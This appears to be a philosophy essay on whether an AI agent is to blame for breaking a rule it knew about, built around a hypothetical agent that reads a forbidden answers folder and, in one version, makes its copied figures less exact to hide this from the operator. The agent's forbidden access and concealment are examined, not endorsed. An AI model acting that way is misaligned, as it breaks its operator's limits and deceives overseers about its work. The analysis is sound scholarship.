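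FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates the difficulty. People often feel guilty while they act, or hide what they are doing, and both are evidence that they know better. Neither sign is conclusive. Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont, told a court that altering data had come to seem right to him because people in his lab depended on him for their salaries. If he was telling the truth, he hid the tampering because he knew that others would think it wrong. Similarly, an agent that makes its copied figures less exact to hide the copying has registered that the operator would object, but it may not have judged that it shouldn't have read the folder.

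How volitionists should treat idle awareness depends on Zimmerman's 1997 argument that only active beliefs count toward culpability. He argued that a person can't intend to heed or not to heed a belief unless it is active. They therefore can't act deliberately on an inactive belief or deliberately despite it, and it plays no role in the reason for which they act. On his account, people are culpable only if a belief about wrongdoing does play such a role.

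That last premise resembles the actual-causes view but requires less. The actual-causes view would make awareness irrelevant if it didn't influence the action, whereas under this premise, acting *despite* a belief is enough to give the belief a role. The driver who parked across the ambulance bay acted despite thinking it was wrong, so Zimmerman can blame him even though the thought gave him no motivation to park elsewhere. Zimmerman can't blame an agent if no later computation used its pattern for the prohibition, because that agent made no decision to disregard the prohibition.

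The philosopher Rik Peels replies that stored beliefs can play a role too. Someone who goes to the park for a break from work may also go because it's a nice place and their friends are often there, without thinking about either reason. Similarly, John could attack Mary despite a stored belief that it is wrong, while thinking consciously only of how to avoid getting caught. Peels's account covers many more beliefs, but it doesn't cover a pattern if the agent acted neither because of it nor despite it.

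Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, argues that someone can know a rule, not care about it, and still be blameless for breaking it. He imagines a stranger called Bonnie, who elbows you into the gutter and takes the taxi that has just stopped for you and your two children in the rain. A week later, she tells you that she knew she had no right to it, but didn't care much about you or about doing what's right. Rosen suggests that Bonnie is ignorant after all, because she knows the rule but not how much it matters. He then supposes that a virus had rewired her brain and destroyed her concern for morality. He concludes that she isn't to blame for taking the cab, since her ignorance isn't her fault.

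If that is right, the less a prohibition matters to someone, the better their excuse may be. An agent that registered the rule but gave it no weight could have a better excuse than one that thought it should obey but gave in to pressure.

FitzPatrick objects that volitionists have to excuse far too many people. His example is Mr. Potter, the businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his ruthless treatment of poor families is aggressive but permissible. Potter may never have acted against his own judgment (akrasia), even when he first brushed off people who disagreed with him. Volitionists can answer that our ordinary judgments about people like him are mistaken. But the reason for requiring akrasia was that it seems unfair to blame people for what we couldn't reasonably expect them to avoid. Potter had plenty of chances to learn better, so that reason doesn't excuse him,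 and without it there is little reason to accept the requirement.

### What the act expresses

Another approach is to ask what Potter's conduct shows about his attitude to the families. Quality-of-will theorists such as Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman, Matthew Talbert and Gunnar Björnsson hold that people are to blame for acts that come from a lack of proper regard for others, whether or not they think the acts wrong. Ignorance matters only if it changes what the act shows about that regard. In *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller gives the example of a bookkeeper whose work helps conceal his employer's human trafficking. If nothing in the books hints at the trafficking, his work shows no lack of concern for the victims. But if he notices suspicious entries and avoids thinking about them, his ignorance itself comes from not caring enough about the victims.

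Not knowing that trafficking is *wrong* would not excuse him, because someone who cared properly about the victims would see that it was. So these philosophers don't think people must know an act is wrong to be blamed for it. Most of them do think people must know what they are doing and what will probably result. Björnsson and Angela Smith doubt that even this is always necessary. In Smith's example, forgetting a friend's birthday can show how little the friend matters to you.

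Arpaly doesn't think awareness has to be conscious to count toward praise or blame. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wrongfully "stealing" him from his owner. Huck helps because he sees Jim as a person like himself, though he can't bring this to mind. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise for responding to Jim's humanity. Others disagree, arguing that he doesn't do the right thing intentionally. Whether or not he deserves praise, Huck's awareness determines what he does, even though he couldn't report it.

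In *Responsibility Beyond Belief*, Cloos (2018) argues that knowledge can count against a person who doesn't act on it. In Cloos's example, Cleo keeps slaves and sincerely believes that slavery is permissible, but she knows that her slaves suffer and even sympathises with them. If the slaves found out what she knew, they would resent her more, and they would be right to ask why she still kept them enslaved. Her knowledge gave her strong reasons to stop, and the way she weighed those reasons shows how little the slaves' humanity counted with her.

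This is a good argument that knowledge can increase blame even when it doesn't influence the act. But Cleo knows that people are suffering, not that a rule forbids what she is doing. By the same reasoning, the folder agent would be more to blame if it registered that it was about to waste a month of a company's work than if it registered only that the folder was off limits.

FitzPatrick objects that bad attitudes are not enough to make someone deserve blame. In an example of his that Cloos discusses, Daniel grows up in an isolated religious community whose leaders keep him from other ideas. He contemptuously denounces a homosexual couple, knowing that it will hurt them. His contempt is real, but he had little opportunity to learn better. FitzPatrick thinks Daniel clearly wouldn't deserve blame if a neuroscientist had implanted the contempt in him shortly beforehand.

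Cloos replies that Daniel, unlike someone with freshly implanted attitudes, has had time to make his attitudes his own. Cloos also borrows Smith's distinction between judging someone blameworthy and actively blaming them. It might be cruel to reproach or punish someone who had a terrible upbringing, even if they are blameworthy. Even if these replies fail, the objection doesn't undermine the comparison between knowing and not knowing, because two people with equally deprived childhoods could differ in what they knew when they acted, and the one who knew could still show worse will.

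When an agent's awareness of a prohibition is idle, it matters why the prohibition made no difference. If the agent took the prohibition into account and gave it no weight, it showed disregard for the operator, and its awareness makes the act worse. If a pattern representing the prohibition was in the activations but played no part in how the agent viewed its choice, the act expresses no more disregard than it would have without the pattern. Whether an AI system has a will for its acts to express is a separate question.

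### What the agent could have realised

People sometimes seem to be to blame even though they meant no harm and weren't aware of doing anything wrong. In an example from the philosopher George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She is held up for several hours by a dispute, forgets the dog, and comes back to find it unconscious. Capacity theorists explain why she is to blame by appealing to what she could and should have realised. On Sher's version, people meet the epistemic condition if they are aware of the relevant facts, or if they should and could have been.

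The theorists disagree about what else blame requires. Fernando Rudy-Hiller holds that people are directly to blame for their ignorance if they were capable of knowing better and nothing significant got in the way. Sher adds that the lapse must come from the person's own psychology, though not necessarily from a flaw. Alessandra, for example, might have forgotten because of her devotion to her children.

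FitzPatrick asks whether the person became ignorant through a vice, such as arrogance or laziness. His example is Potter, a businessman who would never rely on one self-interested group of analysts for advice about the stock market. Potter knows what careful thinking involves, but dismisses moral criticism without considering it. We can expect better of him even if he doesn't see this as a failing.

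It is hard to say what someone *could* have realised. We can't simply decide to remember something, so whether our memory works on a particular afternoon may be partly luck. We also lack a clear way to tell whether Alessandra had the capacity to remember the dog. Sher's test is whether she would have remembered in a suitable range of other situations. But she might rarely have remembered in situations as distracting as that one, and if remembering in just one of them is enough to show the capacity, hardly anyone will have an excuse.

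Part of this is easier with an AI system, because we can run the folder job a thousand times and count how often the agent respects the prohibition, whereas we can't repeat Alessandra's afternoon. Someone still has to decide which runs are similar enough to the original and how many successes amount to a capacity.

Capacity theorists don't require awareness for blame, so finding the pattern may not change their verdict. If the instruction was in the text and the agent failed to register it, the agent could still be to blame. If the surrounding software had deleted the instruction, the agent has a better excuse, although finding a folder of answers to the problems it was working on might have been enough warning. An idle pattern is evidence that the system could recognise the prohibition, but not that it could have acted on it.

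### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

Fischer and Ravizza make a similar distinction in their theory of control, as Caruso explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015). The process behind an act must be *receptive*, meaning it recognises reasons, and *reactive*, meaning it turns them into action. The standard for receptivity is higher. The process must recognise reasons, including moral ones, regularly and in an understandable pattern, but there only has to be some situation in which it would react to a reason to do otherwise.

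Weakness of will shows why it is appealing to require so little reactivity. FitzPatrick describes eating a large bowl of ice cream while knowing perfectly well that he shouldn't, given his cholesterol. He recognises the reason not to eat it, but it doesn't motivate him enough. We don't conclude that he has lost control of himself, since he would presumably stop eating if someone told him the ice cream was poisoned.

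Rosen uses "ordinary weakness of will" for a different failing, in which a person loses confidence in their judgment when it is time to act and persuades themselves that the alternative is at least as reasonable. Volitionists count this as a form of ignorance, so it may be an excuse. The agents in Lee and colleagues' tests that reasoned their way to mistaken exceptions seem more like this person than like FitzPatrick with his ice cream.

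People with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse, are a harder case. Many can say what other people condemn, but this seems to have little influence on them. Philosophers disagree about whether they are to blame for the harm they do, partly because it is unclear what they know. They may understand moral reasons as well as anyone else and not care, or they may have learned what people forbid without grasping why it matters.

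On the first interpretation, Fischer and Ravizza's test allows for blame. On the second, someone with psychopathy isn't receptive to moral reasons and so fails the test, even if the threat of prison reliably stops them. Quality-of-will theorists have less need to choose between these interpretations. They think a person who knows that they are hurting someone and treats the pain as no reason to stop shows the kind of disregard that deserves blame.

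Idle awareness in an AI system raises the same doubt. The pattern might be a reason that the system recognised but did not act on, or just a label that distinguishes forbidden from permitted acts without giving the system a reason to do anything. The first description is more plausible if the system sometimes stops *because* an act is forbidden.

### Information that never reaches the whole agent

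In his 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy argued that people are to blame for an act only if they are conscious of at least some of the facts that make it bad. He doesn't think this is enough for blame, since he holds for other reasons that nobody is ever truly to blame. He counts people as conscious of information if they could easily retrieve it for reasoning, without a leading question, and it is shaping their thought or behaviour at the time. He doesn't mean felt experience, and *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) likewise argues that a lack of awareness excuses people, not a lack of feeling.

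His argument relies on global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many otherwise separate systems. Information that stays local can still drive complicated behaviour. In May 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He argued that he had been sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him.

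Levy thinks that people in this state follow *action scripts*, well-practised chains of movements in which each step triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Parks responded to the road well enough to drive, but he was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging him to stop. That fact was therefore never checked against his beliefs, commitments and goals, so the killing did not express them. Levy argues that Parks also lacked the control that Fischer and Ravizza require, because a script responds only to a narrow range of reasons.

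The same thing can happen to people who are awake. In a 2005 experiment that Caruso describes, Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Participants favoured the man whichever quality he had, and treated that quality as the more important one. They could check "a police chief should be streetwise" against their values, but not the preference for a man, because they didn't know it was influencing them. Levy concludes that the choice was sexist but that they were not directly to blame for its sexism, assuming they would have revised the choice if they had noticed.

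However, people can be to blame for an action without being conscious of everything that influenced it. In another experiment, researchers told some seminary students to hurry. Only 10% of them stopped to help a man slumped in a doorway, compared with 63% of those who had time. The students may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, but they knew what they were doing and could check it against their values, so Levy thinks they could be to blame.

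Suppose that a probe finds "forbidden" in the folder agent's activations, but the representation is confined to one part of the system. The agent can't mention the prohibition when asked about the folder or use it in planning, and the pattern never engages the agent's general tendency to follow instructions. On Levy's account, the agent is like Parks, because whatever commitment it has to obeying the operator had no chance to affect the act. Later layers could still use the pattern, so it may be *available* to the rest of the network, but if none of them does, it has no effect on what the agent does.

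A pattern that shaped neither the agent's reasoning nor its behaviour therefore fails Levy's test. A prohibition that the agent considered but gave no weight could pass, even if the agent would have made the same choice without it. But having an influence isn't enough to pass. Levy excuses the participants even though the preference for a man affected their ratings. So a pattern that made the agent less likely to open the folder, or helped it hide having done so, would not make the agent blameworthy if the information never reached the rest of the system.

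Some critics of the science deny that flexible control requires the brain to bring information together in this way, and others deny that only consciousness can do it. Quality-of-will theorists can also object that many background thoughts would come to mind if we cared more about them, so their staying in the background can itself show what we value. That seems right about the bookkeeper who pushed away his suspicions, but not about Parks. To apply this objection to an AI system, someone would have to show that the pattern stayed in the background because of the system's priorities, and not just because of how training had set up the network.

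### Verdicts on the answers folder

The table applies the four theories to the four versions of the case, assuming that an AI system can be a target of blame and that, in the version with no awareness, the surrounding software had deleted the instruction. The verdicts on exploited awareness cover both the reading and the concealment.

| Theory | No awareness | Outweighed awareness | Idle awareness | Exploited awareness |
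|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volitionism | No blame. The agent did not believe that it was doing wrong and had not knowingly made itself ignorant. | Blame only if the agent judged that it should not read the folder, all things considered. If it thought finishing mattered more, it acted from a kind of ignorance. | No blame if nothing consulted the pattern, since the agent did not act despite it. Blame if the agent consciously judged the act wrong overall and went ahead. | Blame only if the agent judged the act wrong overall. Hiding it shows only that the agent expected an objection. |
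| Quality of will | No blame. Opening the folder shows no disregard for a prohibition that the agent knew nothing about. | Some blame. The prohibition mattered to the agent, but not enough. | More blame if the agent considered the prohibition and gave it no weight. No added blame if the pattern played no part in how it saw the choice. | Most blame. The agent used its awareness of the prohibition to deceive the operator. |
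| Capacity | No blame for missing a deleted instruction, unless the folder itself should have been warning enough. | Blame, unless the pressure was too strong for the agent to resist. | Blame if the agent could have used the prohibition in its decision. The pattern shows only that it could recognise it. | Blame is likely. If the agent could use the prohibition to hide the act, it could probably have used it to refrain. |
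| Levy's consciousness thesis | No blame. The agent had no information about the prohibition to check against its values. | Blame is possible if the prohibition was available to the whole system. A push from one isolated part is not enough. | No blame if the pattern stayed in one part or shaped nothing. Blame is possible if it entered the agent's reasoning. | Blame is possible if the agent planned the concealment with the prohibition in view, but not if a narrow routine produced it. |

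## Can current AI systems know a rule, and can they be blamed?

The verdicts in the table assume that it makes sense to blame the folder agent and that a pattern in its activations can amount to knowing about the prohibition. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

### When a pattern amounts to a belief

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could readily use. The strictest sense requires the system to use it.

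A representation has to do more than carry information to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. They wrote these requirements for a model's beliefs about whether sentences are true, but we can apply them to "opening this folder is forbidden".

- **Accuracy.** A probe's readings should be right in cases where we would expect the model to be right. For the folder agent, they should be high when the instructions rule out an action and low when they allow it.
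- **Coherence.** The readings should be logically consistent and survive rephrasing. If "opening the folder is forbidden" scores high, "opening the folder is allowed" should score low. The reading also shouldn't change when the agent reaches the same folder through a shortcut with a different name.
- **Uniformity.** The same pattern should mark forbidden actions in different areas, such as payments and emails as well as files.
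- **Use.** The model should tend to use the representation as it would use a belief when working out what to output.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects what it is meant to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences with "not". The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. A similar check for the folder agent would be to change the operator's instruction to "you may read the answers folder". If the probe still outputs "forbidden", it was probably responding to the instruction's topic.

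Coherence can also mislead, because other properties, such as being widely believed, are about as coherent as truth. Uniformity is partly a convenience for the researchers. A model might track prohibitions differently for each kind of task, which would make its beliefs harder to read but wouldn't show that it had none.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a pattern in a model represents a property of the model's input. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the model must *use* that information to perform its task, and *misrepresentation* must be possible. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a pattern inside the model can misrepresent the word and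 cause errors in later processing.

Suppose the folder agent's "forbidden" pattern appears by mistake when the agent is about to open a folder it is allowed to read. If the rest of the system uses the pattern as a representation of a prohibition, the mistake should sometimes affect what the agent does, for example by making it ask for permission it doesn't need. If the mistake never has any effect, the pattern is wrong only according to the researchers' labels. *Representation in large language models* rejects this third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a system's failures.

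Even a pattern that meets Harding's criteria may not be one of the agent's beliefs, because Harding is concerned with what parts of a system represent, not with what the whole system thinks. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, also argues that even if a brain scan could show that someone was representing the dog being on the mat, it would be hard to tell whether they believed it, wanted it or dreaded it. Similarly, a representation of an act as forbidden might be the agent's own view, its guess about what the operator thinks, or part of a story it is continuing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

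Other accounts of belief start from behavior. On one, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it has that belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike some early ones, behave coherently enough for such predictions to work well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many accounts of belief apply to language agents, partly because the sentences in an agent's memory directly shape its behavior. The operator's instruction might then count as a belief as long as it is in memory and directly shapes what the agent does, regardless of what a probe finds.

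### The dilemma about use

If belief requires use, a pattern that the agent never uses is not a belief. The agent then doesn't know about the prohibition, at least not through that pattern, so the pattern can't make the act worse in the way that knowledge would.

If belief instead doesn't require use, it is much too easy to know things. Baker and colleagues note that the signals leaving the retina already carry information about what an object is, although the brain can't use that information until it has processed them. A driver who fails to notice a stop sign may have had its image on his retinas, but we wouldn't say that he knew it was there. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but the tree doesn't know its age. A model's activations may hold traces of much of the text it has processed. If all of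 these traces counted as knowledge, an agent could hardly ever plead ignorance of anything in that text, and we would learn little from hearing that it "knew" something.

A belief doesn't have to affect everything a system does. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model *tend* to use the representation. The contractor who knew about the hospice would have mentioned the patients if someone had asked who lived next door. She knew about them when she started the pile driver, even though that knowledge didn't affect her decision.

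In the same way, the folder agent's pattern might make it answer "no" when someone asks whether it may open the folder, or keep it out of the folder when the problems are easy. If so, the agent can know about the prohibition even on an occasion when the pattern doesn't affect its behavior. But if the pattern never affects anything, even when researchers vary the conditions widely, we have little reason to call it knowledge. Idle awareness can therefore be either knowledge that the agent didn't use this time or a trace that it never uses.

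In an intermediate case, the pattern might affect what the agent says about its instructions but never what it does. On Harding's account, use is relative to a task, so the pattern could represent the prohibition for answering questions but not for solving the forty problems. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should avoid this relativity. But the relativity seems helpful for judging blame, because if information can shape only what an agent says about a rule, the agent may have been unable to use it to follow the rule.

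None of this refutes the view that only operative knowledge counts. Someone who holds that view can agree that the agent knew about the prohibition and still deny that this makes the agent more blameworthy for an act the knowledge didn't influence.

### Blame as a judgment about character

Whether we can blame an AI system depends partly on what blame involves. Philosophers distinguish *attributability*, which concerns what an act shows about the agent, from *accountability*, which concerns whether others may hold the agent to account, typically with anger or resentment and sometimes with sanctions. If someone steps on your foot to hurt you, you can rightly think them cruel and disapprove, whether or not they also deserve punishment. The act is no evidence of anything bad about them if they did it because a stranger pushed them.

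Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some current or near-future AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He comes across a man lying in a narrow lane. There is no room to drive around the man, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. They also imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. It detects a man in the same position, makes the same calculation and runs him over. If Travis is blameworthy because he was indifferent to the man's life, Tesber seems blameworthy too.

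Altehenger and colleagues use a quality-of-will theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to answer the objection that Tesber is "indifferent" only in a figure of speech. On this theory, agents are to blame for behavior explained by their wanting something bad for its own sake, or not wanting something good for its own sake. So the question is whether Tesber can want things. On one common view, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to produce such behavior, and a designer can give it that function. Tesber could meet either condition. If desires are instead dispositions to feel pleasure, Altehenger and colleagues consider the question open.

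Arpaly and Schroeder themselves think that to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Tesber meets this condition if it is still learning from its profits. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so it may have no such system running when it opens the folder. To apply this theory to the folder agent, one would probably have to appeal to rewards the model received in training.

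Altehenger and colleagues also need to show that a missing desire can explain what Tesber did. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, because rain could easily have come and would have saved them. The fact that aliens didn't give every creature eternal life can't explain it. Similarly, a programmer could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people. Nobody could easily have given a toddler such a sophisticated desire, so on their view the theory doesn't make toddlers blameworthy. But it is odd for Tesber's blame to depend on how easily someone else could have built it differently, since this seems at least as good a reason to blame the programmer. Altehenger and colleagues allow that the designers may also be to blame.

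Another objection is that engineers gave Tesber its goals, so it is no more responsible than a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless however he became that way. Their reply is convincing if blaming him only means judging him ruthless. It doesn't show that Travis or Tesber deserves to suffer for being ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that it does.

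On this account, awareness can matter without influencing the act, much as it did for the contractor who knew about the hospice. The folder agent's awareness counts against it if an agent that cared about the operator's wishes would have used the same information to stay out of the folder. This is hard to test, because giving a network a new concern might also change which patterns its layers use. The missing concern also has to be for something morally important, such as the colleague's work that is wasted when the agent reads the answers. Breaking a pointless rule might show nothing bad about the agent.

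### What blaming an AI system would achieve

Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, ask the more practical question of whether blaming AI systems would still be useful. They doubt that blame could serve as retribution, partly because it probably can't harm current systems. But it could change a system's behavior if engineers or a learning process used it as feedback. We could also use it to start conversations about right and wrong, protest against harm, and signal our values. These uses don't require the target to understand the blame, since we can protest against what slaveholders did long after their deaths.

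Blame can also change a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI butler that has learned to put the staff plan first but later starts neglecting the plan to search the internet for deals. Its owners stop relying on the butler, much as an employer would take a job away from a careless human butler.

What an agent represented matters more for some of these purposes than for others. We can protest against the ruined evaluation without knowing anything about the agent's activations, but those activations may matter to an operator deciding whether to trust the agent again.

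Altehenger and Menges think there might be good reason to blame AI systems even if they are never blameworthy. We normally avoid blaming the innocent because it is unfair to hurt them, and blame may not hurt an AI system. They accept that blaming a system could draw attention away from a company that deserves the blame, and that this will sometimes be reason enough not to do it. The comparison with slaveholders doesn't fully support their view, because slaveholders were people who could be blameworthy. If the folder agent isn't blameworthy, we could protest by condemning what happened and criticizing whoever deployed it.

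### The case that models never choose

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible at all, because responsibility requires the ability to commit oneself to things. Someone who promises to help a friend understands the promise as their own and can later recognize that they have broken it. According to Keshet, this takes thoughts that mean something to the person who has them, and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet thinks that a model's states, like a thermometer's readings, are about things only because people interpret them that way.

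The title refers to the randomness in how software usually picks each token, which can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Keshet points out that an action is free because it is the agent's own, and that being random or unpredictable doesn't make it the agent's own.

This is right about randomness, but something else in the process could still be a choice. If the software always picks the most likely token, there is no randomness left, but we can still ask whether the computation that made "open the folder" most likely was a decision. Keshet answers that the model learned only statistical patterns in language. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this kind of inference from what training rewards to how a system works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we came to track the truth about many things.

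Keshet also replies to several objections.

- *Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists usually care about the causal roles of states inside the system too, so this doesn't fully answer them.
- *Compatibilists* hold that free will requires the right kind of causes, such as a process that responds to reasons, and not an absence of causes. Keshet accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that models respond to statistical correlations and don't recognize reasons as reasons.
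- Models can produce sophisticated *moral arguments*. Keshet notes that a model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

The reply to compatibilists can be partly tested. If the folder agent reliably doesn't open the folder because doing so is forbidden, and opens it when the operator lifts the prohibition, the agent responds to the prohibition in at least a minimal sense. Keshet could say that the agent still doesn't take the prohibition *as* a reason, but then it is unclear what evidence could show that a system does.

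If Keshet is right, represented awareness adds nothing to the agent's blame, however much it influenced the act. It might still matter for judging the developers and operators, who Keshet thinks remain responsible. Keshet's argument doesn't make consciousness an explicit condition, but it does require something like a first-person point of view. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists a lack of consciousness among the reasons philosophers give for denying that current systems are moral agents. If blame requires subjective experience, a "forbidden" pattern can't meet that requirement. Altehenger and colleagues deny that blame requires such experience, and Levy's consciousness thesis requires only that information be widely available within the system.

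### Blameworthy or incompetent?

Fleig-Goldstein also thinks that a system can be blameworthy for violating a norm only if it is committed to that norm, but tests for commitment through behavior. On this view, a system without the commitment is incompetent, and the right response is to repair it or stop relying on it.

A system is committed to a norm if it keeps doing its best to follow it as circumstances change. Following a rule is therefore not enough to show commitment, and a committed system can still break one. One vegan might eat meat at a restaurant with no other options, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third not even then. All three are committed to some degree, and we find out how committed they are by making it harder to avoid meat. Fleig-Goldstein describes an early model, GPT-3, that would often accept a user's false claim that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas the later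 GPT-4 kept to the right answer. On this view, current language models have real but limited commitments, and the limits can be very different from those of human commitments.

To test the folder agent, researchers could make the problems harder, shorten the deadline or tell the agent that nobody will check. They could also point out a violation and see whether it does better afterwards. The agent has some commitment to the rule if it breaks it only under severe pressure, but very little if it apologizes every time and then reads the folder again. The apology by itself is weak evidence, like the "guilty look" that dogs give when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong.

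Fleig-Goldstein holds that whether a committed agent deserves blame for a failure depends largely on whether the agent could reasonably overcome whatever caused it. A driver who misses a speed limit sign while avoiding a dangerous car has an excuse. One who misses it because of stress at work deserves a ticket. One who repeatedly drives drunk should lose their license, because they have shown that they aren't competent to drive.

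On this account, we can conclude very little from finding a "forbidden" pattern in a single run, and Fleig-Goldstein doubts that probes will be able to identify beliefs soon. Whether the agent usually acts on the prohibition matters more. If it does, idle awareness in one run could be a blameworthy lapse. If its awareness is always idle, the agent probably has no commitment to the rule, and we should call it incompetent.

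Tesber, which has no commitment at all to protecting human life, is incompetent by Fleig-Goldstein's test but blameworthy according to Altehenger and colleagues. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Fleig-Goldstein is asking about accountability, and Altehenger and colleagues about attributability. We could judge that Tesber's act was ruthless and still think it pointless to demand that Tesber answer for it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a machine that has never cared about anyone can be ruthless, or is just dangerous.

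### Which part of the system would bear the blame

Even if an AI system can be blameworthy, it isn't clear what counts as the system. The same weights may be used in thousands of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey the candidates in *Where is the Mind?* and mention responsibility as one reason the question matters.

Developers change the *weights*, or the model in general, when they retrain a system. But the weights contain no record of the operator's prohibition, which exists only in a particular run. They also produce very different behavior in different contexts, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and desires to them.

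An *instance* is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. It best matches "the agent that knew and did it anyway". The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores results from earlier tokens and draws on them directly. In one mid-sized model, predicting the 101st token involves 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. A pattern that formed when the agent read the prohibition could therefore still be available when it opened the folder.

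But an instance ends when its job does, and there may then be nothing left to reproach or reform. A commenter in an online discussion, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, argues that language models can't be responsible partly because they lack any "ongoing existence as a coherent thing". This objection is stronger against accountability than against attributability, since we can still call a person cruel after they have died.

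Software can also switch models partway through a conversation. If the first model registered the prohibition and the second opened the folder without registering it, the instance that acted was ignorant of it. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to identify the individual with the *thread* of instances that take over from one another. On that view, the same individual registered the prohibition and opened the folder.

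Judgments like "reckless" fit the trained *character* better, such as the helpful assistant that a developer tries to create, because it can appear in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that the mind could belong to such a persona, grounded in patterns inside the model. But personas can change. Training a model on insecure computer code can push it into a malicious persona in unrelated conversations. If the folder agent had shifted into a different persona, we might learn little about the usual one from its act. We also can't determine what the character knew in this run from its traits alone.

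Requiring consciousness would make the choice harder. Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the physical hardware and the single pass through the network that produces one token. Hardware may serve many users at once, and one conversation may move between machines. A single pass usually produces only a fragment of the command that opens the folder, so it is hard to see how that pass could be to blame for opening the folder.

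*This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds another candidate, the model together with the software around it. This matters most in the version of the case where the model is unaware of the prohibition. There, the larger system received the operator's instruction, but the software dropped it before the model opened the folder. If anything in the system failed, it was the software, and the people who built or configured it are the more natural targets of blame.

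## How the law treats knowledge that did not move the offender

No court could convict the folder agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system is property under current law, with no rights or duties and therefore no liability of its own. But criminal courts have long had to decide how much an offender's knowledge matters, including knowledge that did not affect what the offender did. Similar rules about knowledge help determine when the people behind an AI system are liable.

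### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires its *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The best-known American scheme of these states is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, completed in 1962 as a template for legislatures. The foreword to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), an edition with explanatory notes, lists 34 state codes that it influenced. The four states, from most to least culpable, are these:

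- A person acts *purposely* if it is their conscious object to do that kind of act or to cause that result.
- A person acts *knowingly* if they are aware that the act is of that kind or that the relevant circumstances exist. For a result, they must be aware that it is practically certain to follow.
- A person acts *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
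- A person acts *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

Purpose concerns what the act is for. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, discuss a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On this definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act *because of* that belief. The Code's definition of knowledge does not require the person to act because of what they believe. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a campaigner who blows up a factory that relies on child labor, practically certain that the night guard will die. The campaigner would prefer not to hurt the guard, and so kills the guard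 knowingly but not purposely. The killing would be a knowing one whether or not the thought of the guard made the campaigner hesitate.

The Code classes both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. Some other crimes require purpose, and knowledge alone may not be enough for these. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case, the owner of a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it for their work. He handled their calls as he did everyone else's. The court held that his knowledge did not make him part of a conspiracy, because nothing showed that he meant to further their business.

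Unlike a death, though, a prohibition is a circumstance of the act, not a result. The Code counts a person as acting purposely with respect to a circumstance if they are aware of it, or believe or hope that it exists. Suppose a statute made it a crime to purposely read a file that is off limits. Someone who wanted the contents and knew about the prohibition would be guilty even if the prohibition played no part in their decision.

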